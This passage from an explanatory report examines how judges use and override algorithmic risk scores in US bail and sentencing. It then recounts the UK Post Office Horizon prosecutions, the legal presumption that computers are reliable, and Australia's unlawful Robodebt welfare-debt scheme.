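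The tool alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by imposing more unnecessary cash bail. The judge was clearly better if unnecessary bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits a crime. At lower weights, the data did not clearly favour either. The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and it was too harsh in a similar way. That result is a poor guide to what newer models would do.

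This is the strongest study design in the field, but the results are provisional. They come from one county, cover only first-arrest cases and include about 40 percent of the cases enrolled in the trial. Cash bail also differs from detention, since some people pay it and go home.

### Advice and blame in Kentucky

Judges' use of risk scores can change over several years, as it did in Kentucky. From June 2011, a new policy required judges to consider a risk score and recommended no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points within months. By early 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the economist Megan Stevenson found that judges had returned to their earlier habits. Even at first, the change in bail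 practice only slightly increased the number of people who got out of jail before trial.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the same reform to separate the effect of a forecast from the effect of advice. Kentucky judges could already see each defendant's risk level before June 2011. The reform added a recommendation, while the state kept calculating the risk level in the same way. If judges use a tool only for its forecasts, adding advice to an unchanged forecast should not change their decisions.

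Under the policy, decisions without money bail rose by about 50 percent for low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk defendants, for whom it recommended nothing new. Some of this rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels, though Albright estimates that judges had already been using them in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the other 20 percent, she attributes a rise of 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases to the recommendation itself. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without a score.

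Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the judge's share of the blame. If a released defendant commits a serious crime, a judge who followed official advice can point to whoever designed it. The study is good evidence that personal risk affects how judges respond to an algorithm, but it isn't conclusive, because judges may also have treated the recommendation as a statement of what the state wanted. In slides on the same research, Albright reports that judges departed from lenient advice more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk, so the advice did not benefit all defendants equally.

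### Leniency for the young in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk assessment at sentencing in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared the reforms in Kentucky and Virginia and stressed that the effects of such tools depend on how judges use them. In a fuller study of Virginia (2024), they found that judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and the scores' influence faded over time.

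One reason for the disappointing result was that judges were lenient towards young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the score. Many judges also see youth as a reason for mercy, because they consider a 20-year-old less responsible than a 40-year-old who did the same thing. A judge who spares a young man with a high score may accept the forecast and still think prison would be unjust.

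The judges' departures from the tool's advice also varied with the defendant's race. Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider a possible sign of bias. An agency that lets judges override scores to show mercy to young defendants also has to watch for racial bias in those overrides.

Brandon Garrett and John Monahan found in *Judging Risk* that individual judges in Virginia also varied greatly in their use of the tool. Judges in their survey were divided about whether risk assessment belongs in sentencing at all.

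### When judges overrule a better forecast

In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published a study of how much better a computer might do than bail judges in New York City. They trained a machine-learning model on past cases and simulated its decisions. Outcomes were missing here too, since nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers partly solved this problem by using the courts' random assignment of cases to lenient and strict judges. Some of the people a strict judge jailed closely resembled people a lenient judge had released.

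In the simulation, using the model could reduce crime, which the researchers measured mainly by missed court dates, by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges had particular trouble with the riskiest defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as people with a risk of 48 percent. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than just more of the riskiest.

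The judges also gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release risky people who faced a minor charge and detain safer people who faced a serious one. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, so part of their error probably came from inconsistency.

These figures are an estimate of what could happen if judges always followed the model. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who were given a risk score and could overrule it. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020.

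| Tool's recommendation | Share of cases | Share overridden | Defendants released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 84% | 12% | 88% |
| Detain | 16% | 54% | 54% |

These rates are the opposite of what we would expect if fear of blame were the main cause of overrides. However, harsh overrides slightly outnumbered lenient ones because the tool recommended release so often. Some of the harsh overrides may not have been deliberate, because the researchers counted defendants who failed to pay their bail as detained.

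Angelova and colleagues assessed the quality of the overrides by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated how many of the 80 percent with the lowest scores would have missed court or been arrested. Matching the release rates avoids penalising a judge for being more lenient or stricter than the tool's designers.

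The algorithm did better than 90 percent of the judges, and nearly 70 percent of all judges made overrides that were no better than random. Overall, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, about 15 percent of the average rate.

The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and had similar years of experience and political affiliations, but were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Their advantage seems to come from how they used facts that the algorithm ignored. In a survey, they attached more importance than the less skilled judges to mental health, drug use and money, and less to demographic facts such as race. The less skilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They also became more likely to detain low-risk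 people after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

Meehl's broken-leg problem therefore appears in real courts. Most of these judges saw exceptions that were not there, but a few recognised real ones. Requiring every judge to follow the score would improve the average decision, but it would also stop the best judges from acting on the real exceptions they recognise.

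### Why the tool can win in one court and lose in another

The PSA alone did worse than the judge in Dane County, while the mid-Atlantic algorithm did better than most judges. The studies covered different courts and tools, and they also made different comparisons. The Dane County researchers compared the judge's decisions with the tool's actual recommendations, which were harsher. Angelova and colleagues compared how well the algorithm and the judges ranked defendants by risk if both released the same number.

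In an invented example, 100 people are under arrest and 25 of them would commit a new crime if released without bail.

| Who decides | Bail demanded | Unnecessary bail | Missed reoffenders | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 13 | 18 | 31 |
| Tool, as the county set it | 40 | 24 | 9 | 33 |
| Same tool, limited to the 20 highest scores | 20 | 11 | 16 | 27 |

The tool makes more errors than the judge when it recommends bail for 40 people and fewer when it recommends bail for 20, although its forecasts are the same in both cases. A county that finds its tool too harsh may therefore only need to change the score at which it recommends bail, which is a decision for local officials rather than a statistical question.

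The remaining results are compatible for similar reasons. Kleinberg and colleagues measured what a model could achieve if nobody overruled it, whereas Stevenson measured what happened when judges could overrule the recommendations. Virginia's judges wanted to show mercy as well as protect the public, so some departures that look like errors in a study of reoffending were deliberate. In Kentucky, a recommendation could strongly affect decisions at first and still lose much of its influence within five years.

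Time pressure alone does not explain these results well. In the mid-Atlantic city, bail hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and judges usually decided beforehand from a written report. They still overrode the tool in 18 percent of cases. Lack of time may have made their overrides worse without making them defer to the tool.

### Discretion moves out of sight

The sociologists Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin observed how people used predictive tools in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2021) describes two forms of resistance. Some staff ignored the tools or used them as little as possible. Others blocked or obscured the data that the tools and managers relied on. Police and legal professionals feared that the technology would devalue their skills and let managers watch them more closely.

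This resembles the resistance Porter's thesis predicts from professions with status to protect. But Brayne and Christin mainly conclude that predictive tools move discretion to less visible parts of an organisation, where it is harder to hold anyone to account. A judge's overrides are easy to count, but it is much harder to find the choices of an employee who decides how to record an ambiguous answer, as with the parole staff Lynch knew who graded everybody 2-2.

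Discretion at an earlier stage can be visible. In the mid-Atlantic city, pretrial officers could recommend overriding the algorithm if a supervisor approved, and they did so in about 8 percent of cases. They wrote each recommendation in the report that the judge read. Nearly all were for detention, a pattern the researchers could see only because the officers had to record their recommendations.

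Judges can also use a score to defend a decision they would have made without it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large criminal courts, concludes that they selectively cited scores to justify punitive decisions at pretrial hearings. The judges were trying to get through heavy caseloads, follow the law and withstand public scrutiny. Loomis's judge similarly said that COMPAS had only supported what he already thought. Judges who use a score this way are not deferring to it, but the score makes their decision look more objective than it was.

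### How far judges defer

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk assessments have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. They find no sign that judges rely too heavily on the tools, and they think the tools' fading influence in Virginia should ease fears of automation bias. Their review includes an analysis of 22 earlier studies in which the tools were associated with somewhat less imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

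The evidence supports the review's argument against the strongest fear, that judges will simply do what the computer recommends. Judges often disagreed with the tools in every court where researchers counted. But judges who often override a tool may still defer to it in other cases. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain, even though judges rejected more than half of all recommendations to detain. The review also leaves out Albright's study, which found a much larger effect of advice than the Dane County trial did.

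Automation bias is only one of the dangers. The mid-Atlantic judges would have made fewer errors if most of them had followed the score more often, but the Dane County judge would probably have demanded too much bail by always following it. Whether a judge should defer more or less depends on the tool, its cut-off and the judge, and few courts have measured all three.

The research covers only a few tools, almost all of them in the United States, and includes a single randomised trial of judges. Most of the tools are simple point systems, so the results may not apply to a system that writes a persuasive summary of the whole case file. The studies usually measure new crime by arrests or convictions, which depend partly on where the police patrol. People released in a more heavily patrolled neighbourhood will therefore appear more dangerous, and a researcher may count a judge's sound decision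 to release them as a mistake.

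## The Post Office Horizon prosecutions and the presumption that computers are reliable

Horizon, which the Post Office installed in its branches from 1999, was ordinary accounting software and made no predictions. An American judge can release a defendant whose risk score seems too high, but English criminal courts could not set aside Horizon's figures so easily, because prosecutors presented them as facts about missing money. According to the Law Gazette, more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015.

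### From a shortfall to a conviction

Subpostmasters run local post offices, often inside a shop that they own. Horizon recorded every transaction in the branch and calculated how much cash and stock should be there. At the end of each trading period, the subpostmaster compared this figure with the cash in the branch:

shortfall = cash expected by Horizon − cash counted

If a customer deposits £2,000 and a software fault records the deposit twice, Horizon will show £2,000 more cash than the till contains. The same shortfall would appear if a clerk had stolen £2,000, so nobody could tell from the figure alone whether the cause was a software fault or theft.

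The Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021) records that Horizon had no function for disputing a figure. Subpostmasters had to phone a helpline, and the Post Office then treated the sum they queried as an undisputed debt. They could pay it at once or have it deducted from their future income. A branch could not begin a new trading period until the subpostmaster had completed a statement of its accounts. Some people who could not pay declared cash they did not have to balance the accounts, which is false accounting.

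Most of the prosecutions began when Post Office auditors found a shortfall. The Post Office brought these cases itself as a private prosecutor, so the supposed victim also investigated the crime and decided whether to charge. To make a case for theft, it had to infer that money was missing, which depended on Horizon having recorded everything correctly, and that the subpostmaster had taken it. In the convictions that the court later quashed, the prosecution had no evidence of a loss apart from Horizon's data. Yet investigators asked Tracy Felstead, who was 19 when a judge sent her to a young offender institution, "can you demonstrate how you did not steal the money?"

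Many defendants pleaded guilty, so nobody tested the figures at a trial. Jo Hamilton admitted false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a theft charge if she repaid £36,644.89. Its own investigator had found no evidence of theft. The Post Office also refused to accept a plea that blamed the computer.

### Numbers as fact and numbers as advice

A judge can believe a risk score and still be lenient, because the score is advice. A shortfall in Horizon's accounts, however, is a claim about the past, which a court can reject only if it has some reason to find it unproved.

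The freedom to override, which matters so much with risk scores, is therefore a weak protection against a false fact. A sympathetic judge could give a subpostmaster a lighter sentence, but that would not correct the false £36,000 shortfall. The defendant needed access to the records behind the number and a rule about who had to prove that the software worked.

### The repeal of section 69

English law used to require anyone using computer evidence to show that it was reliable. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a court could not accept a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact unless that party showed that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made the document inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the contents.

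The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that in 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without a replacement. The Law Gazette reports that the Post Office wanted the rule repealed, since a prosecution could fail merely because the evidence did not meet the rule's technical requirements. Parliament repealed it in 1999. From 2000, the year Horizon spread across the branch network, courts instead presumed that a computer had been working correctly.

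A defendant could rebut this presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty. The prosecution then had to prove that the software had worked, and it still had to prove the crime itself beyond reasonable doubt. The presumption saves time when nobody has a serious reason to question a routine record. Prosecutors must also disclose any material that might reasonably undermine their case or help the defence, and this rule should have limited the harm when somebody did have such a reason.

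Fujitsu, the company that ran Horizon, kept an audit trail of every keystroke in a branch, which showed what Horizon had recorded. It also kept separate logs of known errors in the software, which showed whether Horizon could have recorded something wrongly. The Post Office had a contractual right to both, but the Court of Appeal knew of no prosecution among its 42 cases in which the Post Office had disclosed an error log. Defendants therefore had to show that Horizon was at fault without access to the records of its known errors.

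### Seema Misra's requests for disclosure

Seema Misra took over the post office in West Byfleet, Surrey, in 2005. She later recalled discrepancies on every day of her on-site training, although the trainer had watched each transaction. When a shortfall of about £200 appeared in the second week, the trainer followed the helpline's instructions and the shortfall doubled.

An audit in January 2008 recorded a shortfall of £74,609.84. Misra admitted that she had falsified the cash figures for fear of losing her job, and said that her staff had stolen the money. She pleaded guilty to false accounting and denied theft. The Post Office's *Briefing Note on Trial Transcripts in R v Seema Misra* says that on the day before her trial in 2009 she read an article in the magazine Computer Weekly about Horizon's failings. Her lawyers raised the issue in court, and the judge postponed the trial.

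They then asked for Horizon data. Staff at the Post Office objected that its contract with Fujitsu limited the number of such requests each year. In January 2010 the official in charge of disclosure classed an article about Horizon's integrity, which the defence had supplied, as sensitive because the defence could use it to blame the system.

In March the prosecution lawyer Jarnail Singh wanted Fujitsu's engineer Gareth Jenkins to examine the branch's transactions and state whether Horizon had any errors (*Memorandum from Jarnail Singh to Thomas Penny*, 2010). Two days later, and ten days before a new trial date, the prosecution sent the defence a disc of nearly thirteen months' data (*Letter from Rob Wilson to Issy Hogg*, 2010). The defence also asked for paper copies, but Singh refused to print about 430,000 transactions (*Letter to Issy Hogg of Messrs Coomber Rich Solicitors from Jarnail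 Singh*, 2010).

The defence had the disc, so that refusal matters less than it might seem. But a list of transactions rarely reveals a software fault by itself, since a false entry can look genuine. The defence expert, Charles McLachlan, could not examine Horizon's logs or its records of defects and changes, apart from material on one known bug. The prosecution side also prevented him from running his own tests of the screens staff used. Emails in McLachlan's *Seema Misra Criminal Case Study* (2010) show that he depended on Jenkins, the opposing witness, for a spreadsheet of product codes.

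McLachlan could therefore offer the jury only hypotheses. He suggested that badly designed screens might have led staff to enter the wrong figures, or that Horizon might have processed transactions incorrectly. Jenkins rejected most of these ideas. He conceded that he could not exclude errors, but said they could not explain so large a loss.

The defence asked the court three times to stop the case because of missing disclosure, and lost each time. In October 2010 the jury unanimously convicted Misra of theft, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. The journalist Nick Wallis notes in *Barrister criticises Post Office prosecution* (2015) that she was pregnant. A senior Post Office lawyer hoped her case would discourage others from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

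The jury heard two experts argue about Horizon, so the presumption did not decide this case by itself. Jurors also had ordinary reasons to doubt Misra, who had falsified her accounts and first blamed her staff. But they were comparing an engineer who knew the system with a professor who had seen little of it. They did not know that the Post Office and Fujitsu had met shortly before the trial to discuss a bug in a newer version of Horizon, which was affecting about 40 branches. The bug could not have caused Misra's losses, but the Post Office later accepted that it should have told her about it.

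### What 580 claimants could show

The presumption finally failed in a civil case, *Bates v Post Office*. About 580 subpostmasters sued together over issues that affected them all, with six lead claimants. Each person prosecuted alone could point to only one unexplained shortfall, but the group could point to similar shortfalls in hundreds of branches, pay for expert evidence and examine the error logs.

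In 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found 25 bugs in Horizon that could affect branch accounts, and evidence that 22 of them had had a lasting effect. He called the first version of Horizon "not remotely robust". Fujitsu could also change a branch's data without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and a transaction it inserted would look like the subpostmaster's own. The two sides' experts agreed about many of the bugs. The Post Office still disputed Mr Latif's evidence that £2,000 had vanished as he transferred it between terminals, although it had trusted him to train other subpostmasters.

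The group case also exposed a circular argument. In January 2012, Post Office board members asked whether press criticism of Horizon had any substance. They were told, in part, that the business had won every prosecution that relied on the system's integrity. Those victories were poor evidence that the software was reliable, and additional convictions added little, because the defendants had all lacked the same logs.

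Collective litigation was slow. Subpostmasters had reported unexplained losses since 2000, and Misra had served her sentence long before the judgment. But unlike an acquittal in a single case, the judgment discredited Horizon for everybody. It supplied the factual basis for *Hamilton*, in which the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of 42 convictions in April 2021. The judges held that the 39 could not have had fair trials and that prosecuting them at all was an affront to justice. They said the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" by treating the shortfalls Horizon showed as certain losses. In the other three cases, they decided that the prosecution had not depended on Horizon.

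Parliament then quashed the remaining convictions as a group through an Act of 24 May 2024, so people no longer had to appeal one by one (Mayer Brown, *Technology in disputes*, 2025, a law firm article).

Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024) estimates that the Post Office itself prosecuted 736 people between 2000 and 2014. The public inquiry found that about 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted, including in cases brought by other prosecutors, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. Many more paid for shortfalls without being charged. By October 2025, compensation schemes had paid over £1.2 billion to 9,100 people, according to the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*.

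### A trusted ledger, withheld evidence or distrust

Trust in Horizon's figures does not fully explain the prosecutions, because some people inside the Post Office doubted them. Fraser found that some staff had blamed Horizon for discrepancies as early as 2000. A 2010 note about the bug in 40 branches warned that one proposed fix could reveal to branches that Horizon could lose data. That year Rod Ismay, a senior accounting manager, advised that courts would have to halt every prosecution if the Post Office seemed to doubt Horizon. The Court of Appeal did not decide whether individual officials sincerely trusted Horizon, and some may have.

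Distrust of subpostmasters better explains why the Post Office investigated so little. An unexplained shortfall meant that either the software or a person was at fault, and the Post Office assumed it was the person. In 2001 Royal Mail engineers saw "phantom" sales appear at a branch, but Fujitsu still blamed operator error. A barrister for three of the appellants argued that software faults were a more obvious explanation than a sudden turn to crime among so many people of good character. The Post Office had chosen these people for positions of trust. It also had a financial reason to suspect them, since a subpostmaster would pay for the shortfall, while a proper investigation would cost the Post Office money.

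The failure to disclose evidence of Horizon's faults best explains the convictions. Judges and jurors may have trusted Horizon, but they never saw that evidence. When Fraser saw it, he found against the Post Office, even though the law on computer evidence had not changed. Restoring section 69 would probably not have prevented the convictions on its own. In later cases Jenkins ended most of his statements by saying he fully believed that Horizon recorded data accurately, and a court could have accepted that as proof that the computer worked.

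In July 2013 the barrister Simon Clarke warned the Post Office that Jenkins had known of at least two bugs and had not mentioned them. Clarke also advised it to hold regular meetings to collect reports of faults. He soon heard that somebody had ordered minutes from one of these meetings to be shredded. *Disclosure note in relation to the context for 'The Clarke Advice'* records that in January 2014 the Post Office's lawyers still advised that it did not have to disclose anything further to Misra.

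Porter's thesis fits the Horizon case awkwardly. The officials he described adopted calculations because outsiders suspected them of bias. The Post Office instead suspected its subpostmasters, who had much less power, and used its figures against them. Older procedures had looked impartial because people could repeat the calculations, but the subpostmasters could not repeat Horizon's.

### The presumption since 2024

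In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It suggested that any reform should cover evidence generated by software, such as accounting systems and automated fraud detection, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings, which it regarded as merely captured by a device. The Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* reports that the ministry also worried that making prosecutors prove that every device worked could delay cases. Jo Hamilton told Computer Weekly that the prosecution should have to prove the computer was working.

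A group of academics argued in *Probable futures submission in response to call for evidence* that both section 69 and the presumption are out of date. They pointed out that criminal justice agencies now use AI systems whose outputs are uncertain even when the software runs as intended, so proof that such a system was "operating properly" would not show that its output was true.

The ministry stopped taking responses in April 2025. In September 2026 it still promised a summary "in due course" on its page and had announced no new rule there.

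The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has not yet reported on who knew what about Horizon. Its first volume, published in July 2025, covered the suffering of those affected and their compensation. The Department for Business and Trade responded to its recommendations on redress in *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025). In July 2026, the chair, Sir Wyn Williams, said in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026) that the other five volumes would appear together and were still "some months away". The inquiry had not published them by mid-November.

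Some convictions are still in dispute. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's support, and *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (Flinders, 2026) reports delays in reviewing those cases. The Post Office has also objected to appeals over an earlier accounting system called Capture, according to *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026). Branches used Capture in the 1990s, when section 69 was still in force. If the Capture convictions prove unsafe too, they will be evidence that section 69 did not reliably keep faulty figures out of court.

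## Robodebt and later automated assessments in Australia

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government claimed money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The scheme compared the income people had declared while on benefits with the pay their employers had reported to the tax office, and treated many of the differences as debts. The calculation was much simpler than Horizon's, and very few of the claims came before a judge. The Post Office could also make subpostmasters repay a Horizon shortfall without going to court, but it needed a court to convict them.

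### A year's pay divided by 26

Australian law bases income support on what a person actually earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's records usually gave only a total for a longer period. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, bridged the gap with income averaging, which means spreading the total evenly over the fortnights. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the steps:

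1. Take the person's pay for the year from tax records and divide it equally among the fortnights.
2. Compare the result with what the person declared for each fortnight.
3. Where the averaged figure is higher, invite the person to prove that they had not under-reported their income.
4. If they fail to prove it, demand repayment of the benefit.

A hypothetical example shows how this produces a false debt. A warehouse worker earns $1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses the job, then claims benefits for the year's other 13, truthfully declaring no earnings. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight.

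| Per fortnight | First 13, in work | Last 13, on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $1,000 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $500 | $500 |
| Correct cut in benefit | None claimed | $0 |
| Cut in benefit after averaging | None claimed | $200 |

The worker's annual pay is $13,000, and a twenty-sixth of that is $500. The supposed overpayment is therefore:

13 × 0.5 × ($500 − $100) = $2,600

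Robodebt could also add a 10 percent penalty, which would bring the demand to $2,860. The worker owes nothing, but averaging has moved $6,500 of wages from fortnights when they claimed no benefit into fortnights when they claimed one.

A different worker might have earned $500 in every fortnight of the year and hidden it while on benefit for the last 13. That person's tax record would show the same $13,000, but the debt of $2,600 would be real. The annual total is the same for the honest worker and the dishonest one, much as a Horizon shortfall looked the same whether a software fault or a theft had caused it. But anyone who had ever had irregular work could have explained the problem with the annual total, without error logs or an expert witness.

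### From staff checks to automatic demands

The department had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. The overview in *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Tasmanian Times, 2023) describes the older method. Each year, staff selected the roughly 20,000 files that looked most likely to involve an overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to say what it had paid and when. Officers sometimes used averaging, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement that it matched their real income.

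Robodebt still compared tax data with the income recipients had reported, but it dropped most of the checking. The department planned 866,857 reviews for three past financial years, about fourteen times as many as its staff would have completed by hand. It expected most to take place entirely online. Tax data became the main evidence of a person's earnings, and the department could act on it without confirmation from the employer or recipient.

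This reversed the burden of proof. Officers had previously used legal powers to find out whether a debt existed, but now recipients had to show that it did not. They had to do this for periods up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Getting records from past employers could also be hard, because some had closed and some recipients were embarrassed to tell an old boss that they had been on benefits.

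Even careful people could be misled by the first letter, which asked them to confirm the employer's name and the annual amount. Many did so because both were correct, but nobody had warned them that the department would then average the amount and raise a debt. Other letters went to old addresses. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 percent of people made contact, so the designers had good reason to expect that averaging would decide most cases by default. They had also left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters, because calls to staff would have reduced the savings.

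In most Robodebt cases, no official looked at the averaged figure before the department raised the debt. Staff in an American bail court, by contrast, can override a score because they see it before the decision is made. Automation bias and deference both require someone who could have judged the case but didn't, and the department had designed the process so that most cases had no such person.

### Legal advice and the Cabinet submission

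The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, asked its own lawyers about the idea in late 2014. They advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. Policy staff gave similar advice and added that the debts might be wrong. In February 2015, a briefing to ministers still stated that the plan would need new legislation. By early March, the version prepared for Cabinet said that no new legislation was needed. It didn't mention averaging, and it falsely claimed that the way the department assessed income would not change.

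Getting the law changed would have been awkward because, as the Royal Commission pointed out, Parliament would have had to retrospectively alter the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier.

Officials also raised practical objections. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, expressed reservations in 2014 about the lack of testing. Other public servants told the Royal Commission that they had felt silenced when they voiced concerns, and some left the public service.

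The Royal Commission concluded in July 2023 that the method was inaccurate and did not comply with social security law. According to The New Daily (2023), the government had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, or about $2,000 each. Bill Shorten, then the minister for government services, put the number of victims at 433,000, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives the number as more than 500,000. The higher counts presumably include people who received a demand but never paid.

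The Labor government that set up the Royal Commission had campaigned on holding one, so its ministers had an interest in a damning result. The findings on the legal advice are still hard to dismiss as partisan, because they rest on the departments' own documents. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, and found corrupt conduct by two of them, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson. It found that Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they prepared the Cabinet proposal in 2015. It did not find corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Scott Morrison, the minister responsible in 2015 and later prime minister.

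### Tribunal rulings that changed one debt at a time

People who disputed a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, decided the first of five cases in which he explained why Robodebt was unlawful. Shorten told Parliament that the Royal Commission had found at least 424 tribunal cases that dealt with averaging, in an answer recorded in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

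The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the department neither appealed against Carney's rulings nor changed its method. It quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" and carried on averaging. A ruling by the tribunal's first tier cancelled or changed the debt of the person who had appealed, but didn't oblige the department to treat anyone else the same way.

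These rulings also stayed unpublished. An appeal by the department would have moved the case to the tribunal's second tier, where the findings would have become public. By not appealing, the department lost a single debt, usually a few thousand dollars, and avoided a public decision that might have threatened the whole scheme. People who received letters later had no way of knowing that a law professor had already written out the argument they needed. Even 424 cases would be only about one for every thousand people affected.

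The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, was better placed to stop the scheme because he could examine it as a whole. But on 7 April 2017, a month after Carney's first ruling, he reported that it was operating consistently with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. According to the Royal Commission, she had failed to tell his staff about the 2014 legal advice at a meeting in January. When the department later handed over the advice, it withheld the lawyers' instructions and falsely suggested that the advice concerned a different proposal. An outside reviewer who depends on the agency for information can be misled in the same way as a defendant who depends on the prosecution for error logs.

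The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) tried to close this gap. It recommended that the departments report significant tribunal cases to their most senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish first-tier social security decisions that contain important conclusions of law. One person's win would still not be binding in other people's cases, but it would be much harder for a department to lose hundreds of cases without the public noticing, because lawyers could cite the earlier rulings and journalists could count them.

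### The Amato case

Deanna Amato challenged her Robodebt demand in the Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. In September 2019, while her case was pending, the Solicitor-General advised the government that aspects of income averaging did not comply with social security law. In November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income. Later that month it conceded Amato's case, and the court declared, with both sides' consent, that the averaged figures could not establish that she owed the money.

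The Solicitor-General's advice and the lawsuit both contributed to this result. Their effects are hard to separate, because a government that is being sued has a strong reason to ask whether it will lose. Like each of Carney's rulings, the declaration concerned one person's debt, but it was public and came from a court whose view of the law the department could not privately reject. In 2020 the government settled a class action and, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, decided to reduce to zero every debt it had raised wholly or partly through averaging.

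The reasoning in Amato could have applied to the scheme from its first day. A case took more than four years to reach the point of judgment, partly because each debt was small compared with the cost of a lawsuit. Public legal aid therefore mattered a great deal, and the Royal Commission asked the government to consider this role when it next reviewed legal aid funding.

### The savings target and the authority of the number

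Officials had evidence that averaging was wrong, from lawyers before the scheme began and from the tribunal while it ran. This evidence should have weakened any confidence they had in the individual debts, but the scheme continued. That suggests they kept it going for other reasons.

Money explains Robodebt's design much better. The package that contained it was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this one measure. Those savings depended on removing staff from the process, because the department could not review hundreds of thousands of files cheaply if it had to telephone employers. Political pressure favoured the same design. In January 2015 Morrison said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and the Royal Commission wrote of the lengths to which public servants went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". For a senior official, the personal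 risk was disappointing a minister, so career worries would have encouraged the same behaviour as the savings target.

Trust in a number did play a part, but before any individual debt was calculated. The scheme's designers seem to have treated the count of discrepancies between tax and benefit records as a sign of how much money could be recovered. But a discrepancy is not necessarily an overpayment, and staff had probably already recovered most of the money by reviewing the worst 20,000 files each year. A large total in a budget proposal can persuade people who never look at the files. The scheme failed even financially, because the government had to pay to administer it, investigate it and refund the money.

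As with Horizon, suspicion fell on people with less power, in this case welfare recipients whom politicians had described as likely cheats. The Royal Commission found that welfare fraud was minuscule. Recipients had little public standing to argue back, and the department received their objections as hundreds of thousands of separate disputes about payslips.

### When the law changes but the software does not

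Automated welfare decisions caused further problems after Robodebt ended. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, subtitled "when the law is changed but the system isn't", concerns the software that penalises job seekers who do not meet their obligations. In September 2024 the department paused one type of income support cancellation, which the system had imposed automatically on 45 people. Two months later, officials told the Ombudsman's office that some cancellations of another type might have been unlawful.

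The error affected far fewer people than Robodebt but could be worse for each of them, since someone who loses all income support may have nothing to live on. It came from applying outdated law rather than from a bad estimate. A human decision-maker would have had to learn the new law at some point, but a program keeps applying the old one until somebody rewrites it.
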